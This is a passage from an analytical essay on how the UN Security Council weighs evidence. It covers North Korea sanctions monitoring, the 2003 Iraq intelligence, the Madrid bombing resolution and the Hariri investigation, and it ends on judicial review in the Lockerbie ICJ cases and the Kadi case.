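| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 | Cap on coal exports |
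| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 | Limits on oil supplies; ban on textile exports |

The monitoring network expanded over these years, yet the Council took longer to act after each successive test, up to the fifth. The delays came from bargaining, chiefly between the United States and China, over measures that would hurt North Korea's economy and Chinese trade. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over long-range missile launches, although several countries had tracked the launches and nobody disputed the facts. The other thirteen members voted in favour.

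Evidence therefore had a limited effect. An undisputed event helped the permanent members agree quickly in 2006 and 2017, but it was not enough in 2022. In 1993 and 2010, the evidence was incomplete and China was also reluctant to act, so it is harder to tell how much each contributed to the lack of sanctions. Better proof might have made it more embarrassing for China to refuse, but nothing in the later record suggests that it would have led to sanctions.

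### Who gathers facts about sanctions breaches

To find out who was breaking the sanctions, the Council created a Panel of Experts in resolution 1874. The panel eventually had eight experts, including nationals of all the Council's five permanent members. They questioned governments and companies, studied shipping and financial records, and examined seized goods. In 2013, for example, Panama stopped a North Korean ship carrying Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar. Cuba said the weapons were to be repaired and returned. The experts inspected the cargo and concluded that the shipment broke the sanctions anyway.

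The Panel was not a court and could not compel anyone to answer. China and Russia sometimes delayed its reports or pressed for changes. But because its members came from rival states, a government could not easily dismiss a finding they agreed on as one side's propaganda.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date. It also had a direct interest, since the Panel was investigating reports that North Korea was supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine. Shortly before the mandate expired on 30 April, the Panel's monitors examined debris in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and concluded that it came from a North Korean missile. The sanctions have no expiry date and stayed in force, so the veto removed only the Council's own means of monitoring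 compliance.

In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. In October 2025 the team reported on cyber theft and IT workers. Its latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, appeared on 16 September 2026. It deals with a 2017 rule that required all states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

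The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans still work in at least 17 countries and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It puts 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where some enter on student visas and some build military drones. News coverage has narrowed these wide ranges too far. For instance, The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives a figure of around 100,000, the top of the range.

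The team relies on the participating governments and published material. It says it has high confidence in its claims but cannot independently verify everything the media have reported. It warned 35 countries before publication, which gave accused governments some chance to respond, but it printed only the replies it judged to contain new, substantive information.

No permanent member can veto the team's work, so the team can publish findings about Russia that Russia would have tried to block in the Council. But its members are the United States and friendly governments. Paige found that Council members prefer neutral fact-finders, and this team will struggle to persuade a government that does not already trust its members. North Korea called the September report illegal and described its workers abroad as legitimate cooperation. In late October the eleven states and the European Union issued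 a joint statement backing the team's findings and welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions. North Korea replied that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear-armed state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### Whether the sanctions changed the programme

The sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The country carried out five more tests after resolution 1718, and the September 2017 explosion was probably more than a hundred times as powerful as the first. The longest halt in its plutonium production came from a 1994 agreement, negotiated with the United States when North Korea was under no UN sanctions. In July 2007, while the 2006 sanctions were in force, it shut the reactor down again under a deal with the United States and four other countries, and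 did not restart it until about August 2013.

The sanctions may still have slowed the programme or made it more expensive. The size of that effect is unknown, because nobody can observe what North Korea would have built with free access to foreign money and parts. The measures of 2016 and 2017 did hurt the economy, and recorded exports fell by more than 80% in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex if the United States agreed to lift most of those measures. The sanctions therefore gave the United States something to bargain with, but the talks failed because President Trump wanted more than Yongbyon.

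Clear evidence also came late. In 1993, when pressure might have achieved the most, North Korea probably had enough plutonium for at most one or two bombs, but inspectors could not say what it was hiding. A nuclear explosion in 2006 largely removed the doubt, but by then North Korea had learned how to build a nuclear device. Sanctions then had to persuade it to give up a capability it already had.

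The programme is still growing. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its Board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had begun another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that North Korea had four working enrichment plants. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so the agency now monitors construction by satellite and cannot measure what the plants produce.

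## Acting on intelligence and early investigations: Iraq, Madrid and the Hariri killing

In February 2003 the United States showed the Security Council satellite photographs, like those the IAEA now uses to follow building work in North Korea, as part of its case against Iraq. The rest of the case came mostly from intercepted conversations and informants. Other members could check little of it, and the central claim, that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, was wrong. A year later the Council blamed the Madrid train bombings on the wrong group. In October 2005 it imposed binding obligations on Syria after UN investigators reported that Syrian officials had probably helped to kill Rafik Hariri, a suspicion that no court has confirmed.

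### Iraq's duty to disclose

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition authorised by the Council drove its army out early the next year. The Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687 of April 1991, and Iraq accepted them. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear material and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and let inspectors destroy or remove them. The inspectors destroyed large stocks, but Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from them until 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

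On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441 under Chapter VII. It decided that Iraq was in "material breach" of its disarmament duties and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). Inspectors were to resume work within 45 days. ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* explains that Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. Council members stressed that a further breach would not automatically trigger the use of force, according to UN News' *Security Council members say new Iraq measure contains no automatic triggers* (2002).

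The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the UN inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had to present credible evidence. It could not expect others to treat it as disarmed merely because nobody had found a weapon.

Requiring Iraq to account for its weapons is easier to defend than requiring the same of most states. The Council was enforcing the terms of a ceasefire that Iraq had accepted after attacking a neighbour. Iraq had certainly possessed chemical weapons, since it had used them against Iran and its own Kurdish population. The inspectors were therefore asking what had become of known stocks, and Iraq was most likely to have the records. A state that had never had such weapons would have no stocks to account for and no records of their destruction, so it could only deny the charge.

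Even in Iraq's case the method had a weakness, as one of Blix's examples shows. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have hidden them, or they might have existed only in poorly kept records, and Iraq could not clear itself without paperwork that it might no longer have.

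Iraq delivered its declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December. The permanent members received the full text first. The ten elected members later got an edited version, because parts of the original could have helped others build weapons. Britain's ambassador said there was "no doubt" that the declaration contained omissions. According to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002), Syria's ambassador attended the closed meeting on the declaration but did not take part, because the elected members had not seen the full text and could not evaluate it.

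### The American presentation of 5 February 2003

By February 2003 the inspectors had worked in Iraq for more than two months without finding hidden stocks of banned weapons. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, then presented his government's intelligence to the Council, with the director of the CIA sitting behind him. He told members that solid sources supported every statement he made. He said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, had cleaned up chemical weapons sites before inspectors arrived, was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium and had links with al-Qaeda.

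Council members could not see how weak some of the sources were. Powell cited four sources for the mobile laboratories, but the story came chiefly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him and passed summaries to the Americans. In 2011 he admitted he had made the story up. The claim that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in chemical weapons came from a prisoner who later withdrew it, saying he had invented it to escape mistreatment.

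Chesterman (2006), a legal scholar who studied how international law treats intelligence, compares Powell's presentation with a Council meeting in October 1962, where the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, confronted his Soviet counterpart with large photographs of missile sites in Cuba. Powell's photographs showed buildings and lorries, and Council members had to trust an analyst's explanation of what they were for.

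Chesterman also argues that Powell's presentation shifted the burden of proof from Iraq to the United States. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to account for its weapons, and Powell could have just shown that it had failed to do so. By asserting that Iraq had the weapons, he invited his audience to ask whether the United States had proved it. Chesterman thinks Powell persuaded only those who already agreed with him.

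Iraq's representative spoke at the end of the meeting. According to the United Nations summary, he said the meeting's aim was to sell a war that had no legal, moral or political justification. He could deny Powell's claims, but he had to answer on the spot and could not examine the recordings or question the informants.

### What the inspectors said in the same weeks

The inspectors could test some claims that Council members could not. In January France's ambassador had asked governments to give them all relevant information, according to UN News' *Security Council voices full backing for work of UN arms inspectors* (2003), and Britain had already promised to share what it knew. Inspectors then visited sites identified by intelligence agencies and found no banned weapons.

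On 14 February Blix disputed one of Powell's examples. American analysts had concluded from satellite images that Iraq had moved chemical munitions out of a depot before an inspection. Blix said that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. According to the United Nations record, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the same meeting that his agency had found no evidence of ongoing banned nuclear activity, although it had not resolved every question.

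On 7 March, ElBaradei reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that the aluminium tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Blix said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months if Iraq cooperated. His inspectors had also found a violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile, which flew further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq had begun destroying its stock of the missiles on 1 March.

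In the days that followed, allegations about an Iraqi drone showed how an inspection could turn a frightening claim into a factual question. According to the account Scoop published of the March debate, Iraq's representative answered that the aircraft was a small experimental model that had to stay within its controller's sight and flew no further than eight kilometres. He added that inspectors had already seen it and its specifications.

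### The failure to obtain a second resolution

On 24 February, Britain, Spain and the United States had proposed a second resolution that would have declared that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. In March they added a deadline of 17 March. France said it would vote against the text, Russia opposed it too, and the sponsors could not count on nine votes even without a veto. They withdrew it on 17 March and invaded three days later, arguing that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire had revived the Council's authorisation of force from 1990.

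The refusal was a good decision, but it does not show that the Council can detect bad intelligence. Most opponents of the second resolution thought Iraq might well have weapons and wanted to give the inspectors more time. Blix later wrote that he too had suspected hidden stocks. Governments also had political reasons for their positions, and France and Russia had opposed an early war before Powell spoke.

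### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent more than a thousand people, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. In its final report, published in October 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and ended its nuclear weapons programme that year. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, and judged that Iraq had given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s. It thought that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended. Over the following years, American troops found several thousand chemical shells and warheads, all from before 1991.

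Iraq had carried out much of the destruction secretly, without the inspectors resolution 687 required, and had kept poor proof of it, which explains why it could not account for weapons it no longer had. The group also concluded that Saddam had wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he was armed. He therefore had a reason to be evasive even without hidden weapons, although his evasiveness had looked like evidence of them.

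The error about Iraq's weapons mattered much less to resolution 1441 than to the invasion. The Council based its finding of a breach on Iraq's incomplete disclosures and its failure to cooperate with inspectors, and both were real whether or not Iraq still had the weapons. In the preamble the Council also treated the weapons as part of the threat, which was largely mistaken, but the resolution's main remedy was inspection, which could correct that mistake. The invasion, which the Council never authorised, depended much more on the weapons being there.

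### Madrid, 11 March 2004

Ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid soon after 7.30 on the morning of 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, and killed more than 190 people. The Security Council met in New York about eleven hours later. In resolution 1530 it unanimously condemned the attacks, "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA". ETA, an armed Basque separatist group, had killed more than 800 people since the 1960s. The meeting ran from 12.35 to 12.40 p.m., according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Madrid Terrorist Bombings* (2004). The verbatim record (UN Security Council, 2004) shows that the members had settled the text in consultations beforehand.

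The resolution named ETA because Spain, then an elected member of the Council, asked for it (U.S. Department of State, 2004). Spain's foreign minister, Ana Palacio, lobbied hard, and the other members gave in despite their misgivings, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *Annan chides council for blaming ETA Madrid blasts*. Another Reuters report, quoted in Joyner's *Spain Bombings* (2004), said that members could not check the claim.

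The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said after the vote that Spain had intercepted recent threats and that his government had "no information to the contrary". Having none meant little, because the attack had happened in another country only eleven hours earlier and the other members had hardly had time to gather any. Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, said it would be embarrassing if it turned out within two days that someone else was responsible. *U.N. Loses Face Over Hurried Vote on Spain Bombing* (Deen, 2004) quotes both men.

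Baali's worry was justified almost at once. On the evening of the attack, Spain's interior minister announced that police had found a van containing detonators and a tape of Koranic verses. Police arrested three Moroccans and two Indians on 13 March. According to the UN's summary of the letter from Spain (2004), Spain told the Council on 15 March that new evidence pointed to "citizens of other countries", although the investigation was still open. In October 2007 a Spanish court convicted 21 people over the attacks and found no evidence that ETA had taken part.

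### Whether Spain acted in good faith

Spain's ambassador, Inocencio Arias, defended the accusation in that letter. Scoop's *Spain Explains ETA Reference After Madrid Attack* reports that he cited the "immediate background", the information available at the time and experts' analysis of it. The background made ETA a plausible suspect. Police had stopped the group from bombing a train bound for a Madrid station at Christmas, and had intercepted a van carrying about 500 kilograms of its explosives less than two weeks before the attack. Other Spanish parties also blamed ETA in the first hours, although it had never killed on anything like this scale.

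The Spanish government also had a political interest in who was blamed. It had supported the invasion of Iraq against strong public opposition, and voters might hold that against it if Islamist militants had bombed the trains. Deen cites a report in the newspaper *El País* that Palacio told Spanish ambassadors to use every opportunity to confirm ETA's guilt and dispel doubts. An unnamed Asian diplomat told him that Spain had taken the Council "for a mighty ride". The instruction to ambassadors suggests that the government wanted the question settled before its police had established who was responsible, but neither statement proves that Spain knew the charge was false when the Council voted.

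The Council did not need to know who had planted the bombs to condemn the bombing. It described the attack, "like any act of terrorism", as a threat to peace and security, which was true whoever was responsible. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and its appeal to states to help catch the perpetrators did not depend on naming them. The Council had condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Bali and Moscow in 2002 without naming a group. In this case too, waiting a week before blaming anyone would have done no harm. Under the decision rule set out earlier, an accusation that prevents no harm requires near certainty.

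### Whether the Council corrected resolution 1530

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had not mentioned ETA in his own statement on the bombings. On 16 March he said there was a lesson in the episode for everybody, including Council members. Deen wrote the same day that diplomats expected the Council to make an official statement about its mistake. The Council made no such statement, and it has neither amended nor withdrawn the resolution. The UN library's summary of *Resolution 1530* (2004) still names ETA as the perpetrator.

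The closest thing to a correction came from Arias at a press conference on 26 March. He admitted that the Council had rushed to its conclusion and then said, "We have to apologize for that" (United Nations, 2004). He was there to present a resolution on counter-terrorism, and he made the remark only because journalists asked him about Madrid.

In *Naming and Shaming*, O'Donnell (2006) treats the case as a test of how easily a state can manipulate the Council and asks what legal consequences a plainly incorrect resolution should have. Nobody had lost money or liberty through this resolution, so there was little to undo. The members still did not correct it, although a correction would have caused them only some embarrassment.

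### The Hariri investigation

A truck bomb in Beirut killed Rafik Hariri and 21 other people on 14 February 2005. He had fallen out with Syria, which had kept troops in Lebanon since 1976 and strongly influenced the Lebanese government. Many Lebanese blamed Syria, which withdrew its forces in April under heavy pressure.

The Council took more care over the facts after the Hariri killing than it had after Madrid. It first condemned the killing without naming a culprit. A small UN team then went to Beirut and reported in March 2005 that the Lebanese investigation was seriously flawed. In April, the Council adopted resolution 1595, which created an international commission, led by the German prosecutor Detlev Mehlis, to help the Lebanese authorities investigate.

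Mehlis delivered an interim report on 20 October. His commission had interviewed more than 400 people and found "converging evidence" that both Lebanese and Syrian officials were involved. The commission inferred much of this from Syria's position in Lebanon. It reasoned that Syrian and Lebanese intelligence services watched the country so closely that others could hardly have prepared such a complex attack without their knowledge. The International Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about Albania in *Corfu Channel*, but only after hearing both sides and under a strict test for such inferences. Mehlis wrote that his inquiry was incomplete and that everyone remained innocent until proven guilty.

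Eleven days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1636 under Chapter VII. It determined that the killing and its implications were a threat to the peace, and took note "with extreme concern" of the commission's conclusion about the officials. Syria had to cooperate fully and detain any of its officials or citizens whom the commission suspected. All states had to impose travel bans and asset freezes on anyone whom the commission or Lebanon named as a suspect, unless a member of a new Council committee objected within two working days. The Council added that these measures did not prejudge guilt. France, Britain and the United States had wanted to threaten Syria with wider sanctions, but dropped the threat to win over the remaining members.

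After the vote, Syria's foreign minister, Farouk al-Sharaa, objected to inferring from Syria's control in Lebanon that it had known of the plot. He said the same reasoning could be used to accuse the American, Spanish and British governments of knowing in advance about the attacks on New York, Madrid and London. Britain's foreign secretary called the comparison grotesque. Al-Sharaa had a point, since a security service can miss a plot in a country it watches, but Syria's suspected motive and its hold over Lebanon's services made the cases less alike than he suggested.

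### What the tribunal found

Some of the evidence soon weakened. In November 2005 one of the commission's witnesses said on Syrian television that he had lied under pressure and for money. His retraction was hardly more trustworthy than his testimony, since he made it in the country he had accused, but investigators could no longer rely on him.

Lebanon had arrested four of its generals at the end of August 2005, on the commission's recommendation. They spent three years and eight months in prison without charge. The Council had set up the Special Tribunal for Lebanon near The Hague to try the case. In April 2009 one of its judges ordered the generals' release, after the tribunal's prosecutor told him that the evidence was not credible enough for an indictment.

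The tribunal instead tried members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement and political party allied with Syria and Iran. The prosecution relied mainly on phone records. Analysts found groups of phones whose users had followed Hariri's movements for weeks and stopped calling shortly before the explosion. They then matched some of these phones to the suspects' personal phones. The accused never appeared, and court-appointed lawyers defended them without their instructions.

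In August 2020 the trial judges convicted Salim Ayyash of taking part in the killing and acquitted three others. They thought that Syria and Hezbollah might have had motives to kill Hariri, but they found no evidence that Hezbollah's leaders were involved and no direct evidence of Syrian involvement. In March 2022 the appeal judges convicted two of the acquitted men, Hassan Merhi and Hussein Oneissi. Both had helped to prepare a video, which Al Jazeera received on the day of the bombing, in which a man falsely claimed responsibility on behalf of a previously unknown Islamist group. If the Council had named culprits within hours, as it did after Madrid, it might have repeated that false claim.

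The judgments neither confirm nor refute the suspicion against Syria. The tribunal could try only individuals, and no Syrian was among the accused. Still, with far more evidence and fifteen more years, it could not establish what the Mehlis commission had treated as likely. Even the prosecutor abandoned the suspicion against the four generals.

This decision depended more on the commission's findings than resolution 1530 did on naming ETA. A bombing that killed a former prime minister and destabilised Lebanon could be a threat to the peace whoever had ordered it, so that determination stands. The order to Syria to detain its own officials is harder to justify without the suspicion against them. But the Council mostly demanded help with an investigation, which was a reasonable response to serious but incomplete evidence. The Council's committee never listed anyone, so no one faced an asset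 freeze or travel ban under the resolution. The generals suffered most from the early investigation, but Lebanon had detained them before the Council adopted the resolution.

### Access, reply and correction

Chesterman points out that in 2003 the Council had no procedure for testing the American evidence or making its own findings of fact. Mackmurdo (2004), in *Intelligence and the UN*, argued that the Council had to be able to assess intelligence to act responsibly against clandestine threats. A proposal in 2000 for a small analysis unit in the UN Secretariat had already failed. Chesterman writes that it had no chance once people called it a "CIA for the UN", and that governments were chiefly worried about outsiders commenting on their internal affairs. Annan's later proposal for a unit half the size also failed.

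More analysts might have helped. Australia's intelligence agencies had similar but more limited material than their American and British counterparts, yet they reached more cautious conclusions about Iraq that proved closer to the truth. Australia's government joined the invasion anyway, so better analysis would not necessarily have changed any votes. The Council's best check on secret intelligence in 2003 was to send inspectors to the places it described. Inspections protect the sources, but they work only if the accused state lets the inspectors in and the evidence is still there when they arrive.

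The accused had little chance to influence the decisions. Iraq could reply to Powell only from what it had just heard, and Syria spoke after the Council had voted. ETA denied carrying out the Madrid bombings the next day, but it was not a state and had no right to take part in the Council's discussion. Few governments would have wanted to hear from a terrorist group, but the Council could have avoided the problem by attributing the accusation to Spain.

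Neither the Charter nor the Council's rules of procedure requires the Council to reopen a decision when its factual basis proves wrong. The International Court of Justice can revise a judgment within ten years if a party discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew at the time. The Council can pass a new resolution at any time, but someone has to propose it, and any permanent member can veto it.

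In June 2007 the Council closed the UN inspection mission for Iraq through resolution 1762, almost three years after the Iraq Survey Group had reported. It did not withdraw what it had said about Iraq's weapons in 2002. Fourteen members voted in favour, and Russia abstained, complaining that the Council was ending the inspections without a clear answer on whether the weapons had existed.

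## Who can review the evidence afterwards

No court hears appeals from the Security Council. A state that contests the Council's evidence must instead sue another government, under a treaty that gives a court jurisdiction over their dispute. Libya did this in 1992, and its cases against Britain and the United States lasted eleven years without producing a ruling on the Council's decision. People and companies under UN sanctions have had more success, in European courts and before an Ombudsperson whose office the Council created in 2009.

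### Libya's request of March 1992

Libya brought both cases to the International Court of Justice on 3 March 1992, four weeks before the Council imposed sanctions. It could not sue the Council, because only states can be parties to cases before the Court. It relied on the Montreal Convention, an aviation treaty that it said entitled it to try the two Lockerbie suspects itself. The judges would therefore have to interpret that treaty, and neither side asked them to decide who had bombed the aircraft.

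Libya also asked for urgent protection while the cases were pending. It wanted the Court to forbid Britain and the United States from coercing it into handing over the suspects, and to call on them to refrain from coercion until the judges had ruled on that request. Vice-President Shigeru Oda, who was presiding, declined to make that call when the hearings opened on 26 March. The hearings closed on 28 March, and the Council adopted resolution 748 three days later.

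The judges then asked the parties what difference the resolution made. Libya answered that neither the Court nor the Council ranked above the other. It accused the Council of calling the situation a threat as a pretext for avoiding the Montreal Convention. Britain replied that the resolution bound both states and prevailed over the Convention.

On 14 April, the day before the sanctions took effect, the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request for interim protection by eleven votes to five. The majority held that, prima facie, the duty to carry out the Council's decisions covered resolution 748 and, under Article 103, prevailed over the Montreal Convention. Whatever rights Libya had before 31 March were therefore no longer suitable for such protection. The majority added that an order would probably harm the rights that Britain appeared to have under the resolution.

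The judges applied this low standard only to the resolution's legal force. They did not examine the evidence about Lockerbie, and they left every question of fact and law open for the full hearing. But the defendants, Britain and the United States, had voted for the resolution that defeated the request. With enough support in the Council, a permanent member that is being sued can change the law that applies to its case before the court rules.

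### The judgment of 1998

Britain and the United States later asked the judges to end the cases without a full hearing. They argued that there was no real dispute about the Montreal Convention, since Libya's dispute was now with the Council. They also said resolutions 748 and 883 had settled the matter, making Libya's claims inadmissible or at least moot.

On 27 February 1998 the International Court of Justice let Libya's case against Britain go ahead. It found a genuine dispute over whether the treaty governed the bombing, and over the duties to prosecute suspects and share evidence. It held that the only date that mattered for admissibility was 3 March 1992, when Libya filed its application. The Council adopted both binding resolutions after that date, so they could not affect admissibility. Resolution 731 was earlier, but it was only a recommendation.

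The judges postponed Britain's remaining argument, that the resolutions had left Libya's claims without any purpose, until the full hearing. To accept it, they would have had to decide that Libya's treaty rights conflicted with the resolutions and that the resolutions prevailed, and the full hearing would address those same questions. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 27 February 1998* (1998) gives the votes in the American case, where the Court reached the same conclusions.

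| Question | Libya v. United Kingdom | Libya v. United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Court have jurisdiction? | Yes, 13–3 | Yes, 13–2 |
| Are Libya's claims admissible? | Yes, 12–4 | Yes, 12–3 |
| Must the effect of the resolutions wait for the full hearing? | Yes, 10–6 | Yes, 10–5 |

Libya won because it filed its case before the Council adopted binding measures. A state that files afterwards cannot use that argument, and would have to deal with Article 103 from the start.

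A full hearing might have brought some of the Lockerbie evidence before the Court. Libya complained that Britain had sent it only a statement of the alleged facts, with no evidence that Libyan judges could use. Britain said that it had also supplied the charges and the arrest warrant, and that this was enough. It warned the Court that handling evidence at a full hearing "might raise serious problems". But the issue would have been whether Britain owed Libya more documents, which is a different question from whether the documents proved the allegations.

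Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American president, thought the judges should have ended the case. In *Dissenting Opinion of President Schwebel* (Schwebel, 1998), he argued that later events can deprive a claim of its purpose, as the Court had accepted in earlier cases, and that the Council's resolutions had done so here. He feared the judgment would give Libya an excuse to keep defying the Council and show other states how to do the same.

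Sir Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court whom Britain had chosen to sit in its case, was blunter. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Sir Robert Jennings*, Jennings (1998) called Libya's use of the treaty a "highly artificial device" for gaining time. Many treaties, including ordinary treaties of friendship and commerce, contain a clause that sends disputes to the Court, and he warned that governments could use any of them to tie up the Council in litigation when it might have to act very quickly. Both men had links to the defendants, but Oda, a Japanese judge, also dissented in both cases.

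The record only partly supports their fears. The litigation never suspended the sanctions, so it did not stop the Council from acting. But the judgment may have strengthened Libya's position before Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country that August. African opposition to the sanctions also had other causes.

The Court never held the full hearing, so whether resolution 748 was lawful remains undecided. After exchanging all their written arguments, the parties told the judges on 9 September 2003 that they had agreed to drop both cases "with prejudice", meaning Libya could not bring the claims again. The International Court of Justice's press release *Questions of Interpretation and Application of 1971 Montreal Convention* (2003) records that the Court removed the cases from its list the next day. Two days later the Council lifted the sanctions. *The 2003 Judicial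 Activity of the International Court of Justice* links the withdrawal to that decision and to Libya's acceptance of responsibility for the bombing.

### The case against review by the Court

Schwebel argued in his dissent that the Court has no general power to review the Council's decisions, least of all its findings under Article 39. He noted that neither the Charter nor the Court's Statute mentions such a power, and that the Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for peace. He reasoned that if the Court could overrule the Council, the Court would hold that primary responsibility instead.

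He also relied on the 1945 San Francisco conference, where Belgium proposed that a state in a dispute before the Council could ask the Court whether a recommendation or decision infringed its essential rights. If the Court agreed, the Council would have to reconsider or pass the dispute to the General Assembly. The Soviet delegate objected that the Council might end up as a defendant. Britain's delegate said the delay would put "a powerful weapon" in the hands of a state planning aggression. Belgium withdrew the proposal.

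This history is good evidence that the great powers did not want judges to supervise the Council, but it does not settle the matter. The proposal concerned the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Belgium withdrew it after the other delegates made clear that the Council's recommendations in that field would not be binding. That reassurance does not help a state facing binding sanctions. Schwebel inferred instead that governments which refused even modest review of recommendations would never have accepted it for enforcement.

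The conference also rejected a Belgian plan under which disagreements between UN bodies about the Charter would go to the Court. But its report noted that two states which disagree about what the Charter means can take their dispute there, as with any other treaty. Schwebel accepted this, and that the judges may have to interpret the Council's resolutions when deciding such a dispute, but he denied that they could set a resolution aside.

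Schwebel's procedural objection is the hardest to answer. The Council cannot appear before the Court, so the judges would rule on its decision without hearing from it. Their judgment would bind only the two states in the case. Every other member would still have to apply the sanctions, so the winning state's assets would stay frozen almost everywhere. Schwebel also asked what would happen if the Council replied that the Court had exceeded its own powers.

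Both dissenters thought the Council was subject to the law. Jennings wrote that nobody can claim the authority of the law and also claim to stand above it. But he thought the law assigns the decision under Article 39 to the Council, and that a court case between two parties is a poor way to make political judgments. That objection is weaker when the dispute is about a fact, such as who put a suitcase on an aircraft.

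### The case for review

Supporters of review can point out that the Court has already examined UN decisions while denying that it reviews them. South Africa had administered Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. The Council then asked the Court for an advisory opinion (a non-binding answer to a legal question) on what this meant for other states. South Africa and France objected that the Assembly had exceeded its powers.

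In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), the International Court of Justice said that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over UN bodies, the statement that opponents of review quote most. In the same paragraph, however, the judges said they would consider the objections to the UN decision because the parties had raised them. They examined the objections at length and rejected them all. If they had found one convincing, they could hardly have told other states to act on the decision. This differs from review mainly because the Court had no formal power to annul the decision.

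One of South Africa's objections was that the Assembly should have investigated the facts in detail before finding that the country had failed in its duties. The judges replied that South Africa had refused to report to the UN or accept its supervision, and that their own earlier rulings had put this beyond dispute. They therefore did not need to examine the more contested charge that it had neglected the welfare of Namibia's people. The Council's later finding against Libya similarly relied on an undisputed refusal, which made it unnecessary to prove the other charges.

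In the Lockerbie cases, Judge Francisco Rezek argued for judicial review of Council decisions. According to the Court's summary, he thought that judges may scrutinise another UN body's decision whenever they need to in order to settle a case, and that the Court was the natural place for this because it does not take political instructions. According to *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, whether an eventual ruling would be compatible with the Council's decisions was a question for a later stage and did not bar the case from starting. By 1998 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal had also examined a Council decision, in Tadić's case, though only to settle their own jurisdiction.

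The most developed argument came from a case Bosnia brought against Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention. In 1991 the Council had banned arms supplies to the whole of Yugoslavia. After Bosnia became independent, the ban kept its government short of weapons, while the Bosnian Serbs could use the old Yugoslav army's weapons. Bosnia argued that the embargo denied it the means to prevent genocide.

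In *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht* (1993), Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia had chosen to sit in its case, took that argument seriously. He accepted that judges should not replace the Council's view of what threatens the peace with their own, but he thought they had to insist that UN bodies obey the rules that govern them. Article 103 places the Council's decisions above other treaties, but he reasoned that it cannot place them above a peremptory norm such as the ban on genocide. He thought the embargo's legal force was in doubt if it made states help a genocide, even unintentionally. He proposed only that the Court draw the Council's attention to the problem, which the majority did not do.

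His reasoning gives a state a defence against measures that would require it to breach a peremptory norm, but offers little to a state that complains that the Council got the facts wrong. A trade embargo based on a factual mistake may be unjust and costly without breaching any such norm. No judge in these cases proposed a test for the evidence behind a finding under Article 39.

### Kadi and the courts of the European Union

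When a committee of the Council puts a person or company on a sanctions list, governments freeze the listed party's assets under their own laws, which their own courts can usually examine. In the European Union, an EU regulation imposes the freeze, so EU judges can strike down the regulation without claiming authority over the Council.

In October 2001, a Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets. The committee gave him no evidence and no hearing. He challenged the freeze in the EU's courts. In 2005 a lower court ruled that it could test a measure carrying out a Council resolution only against peremptory norms, and that he had no case under them.

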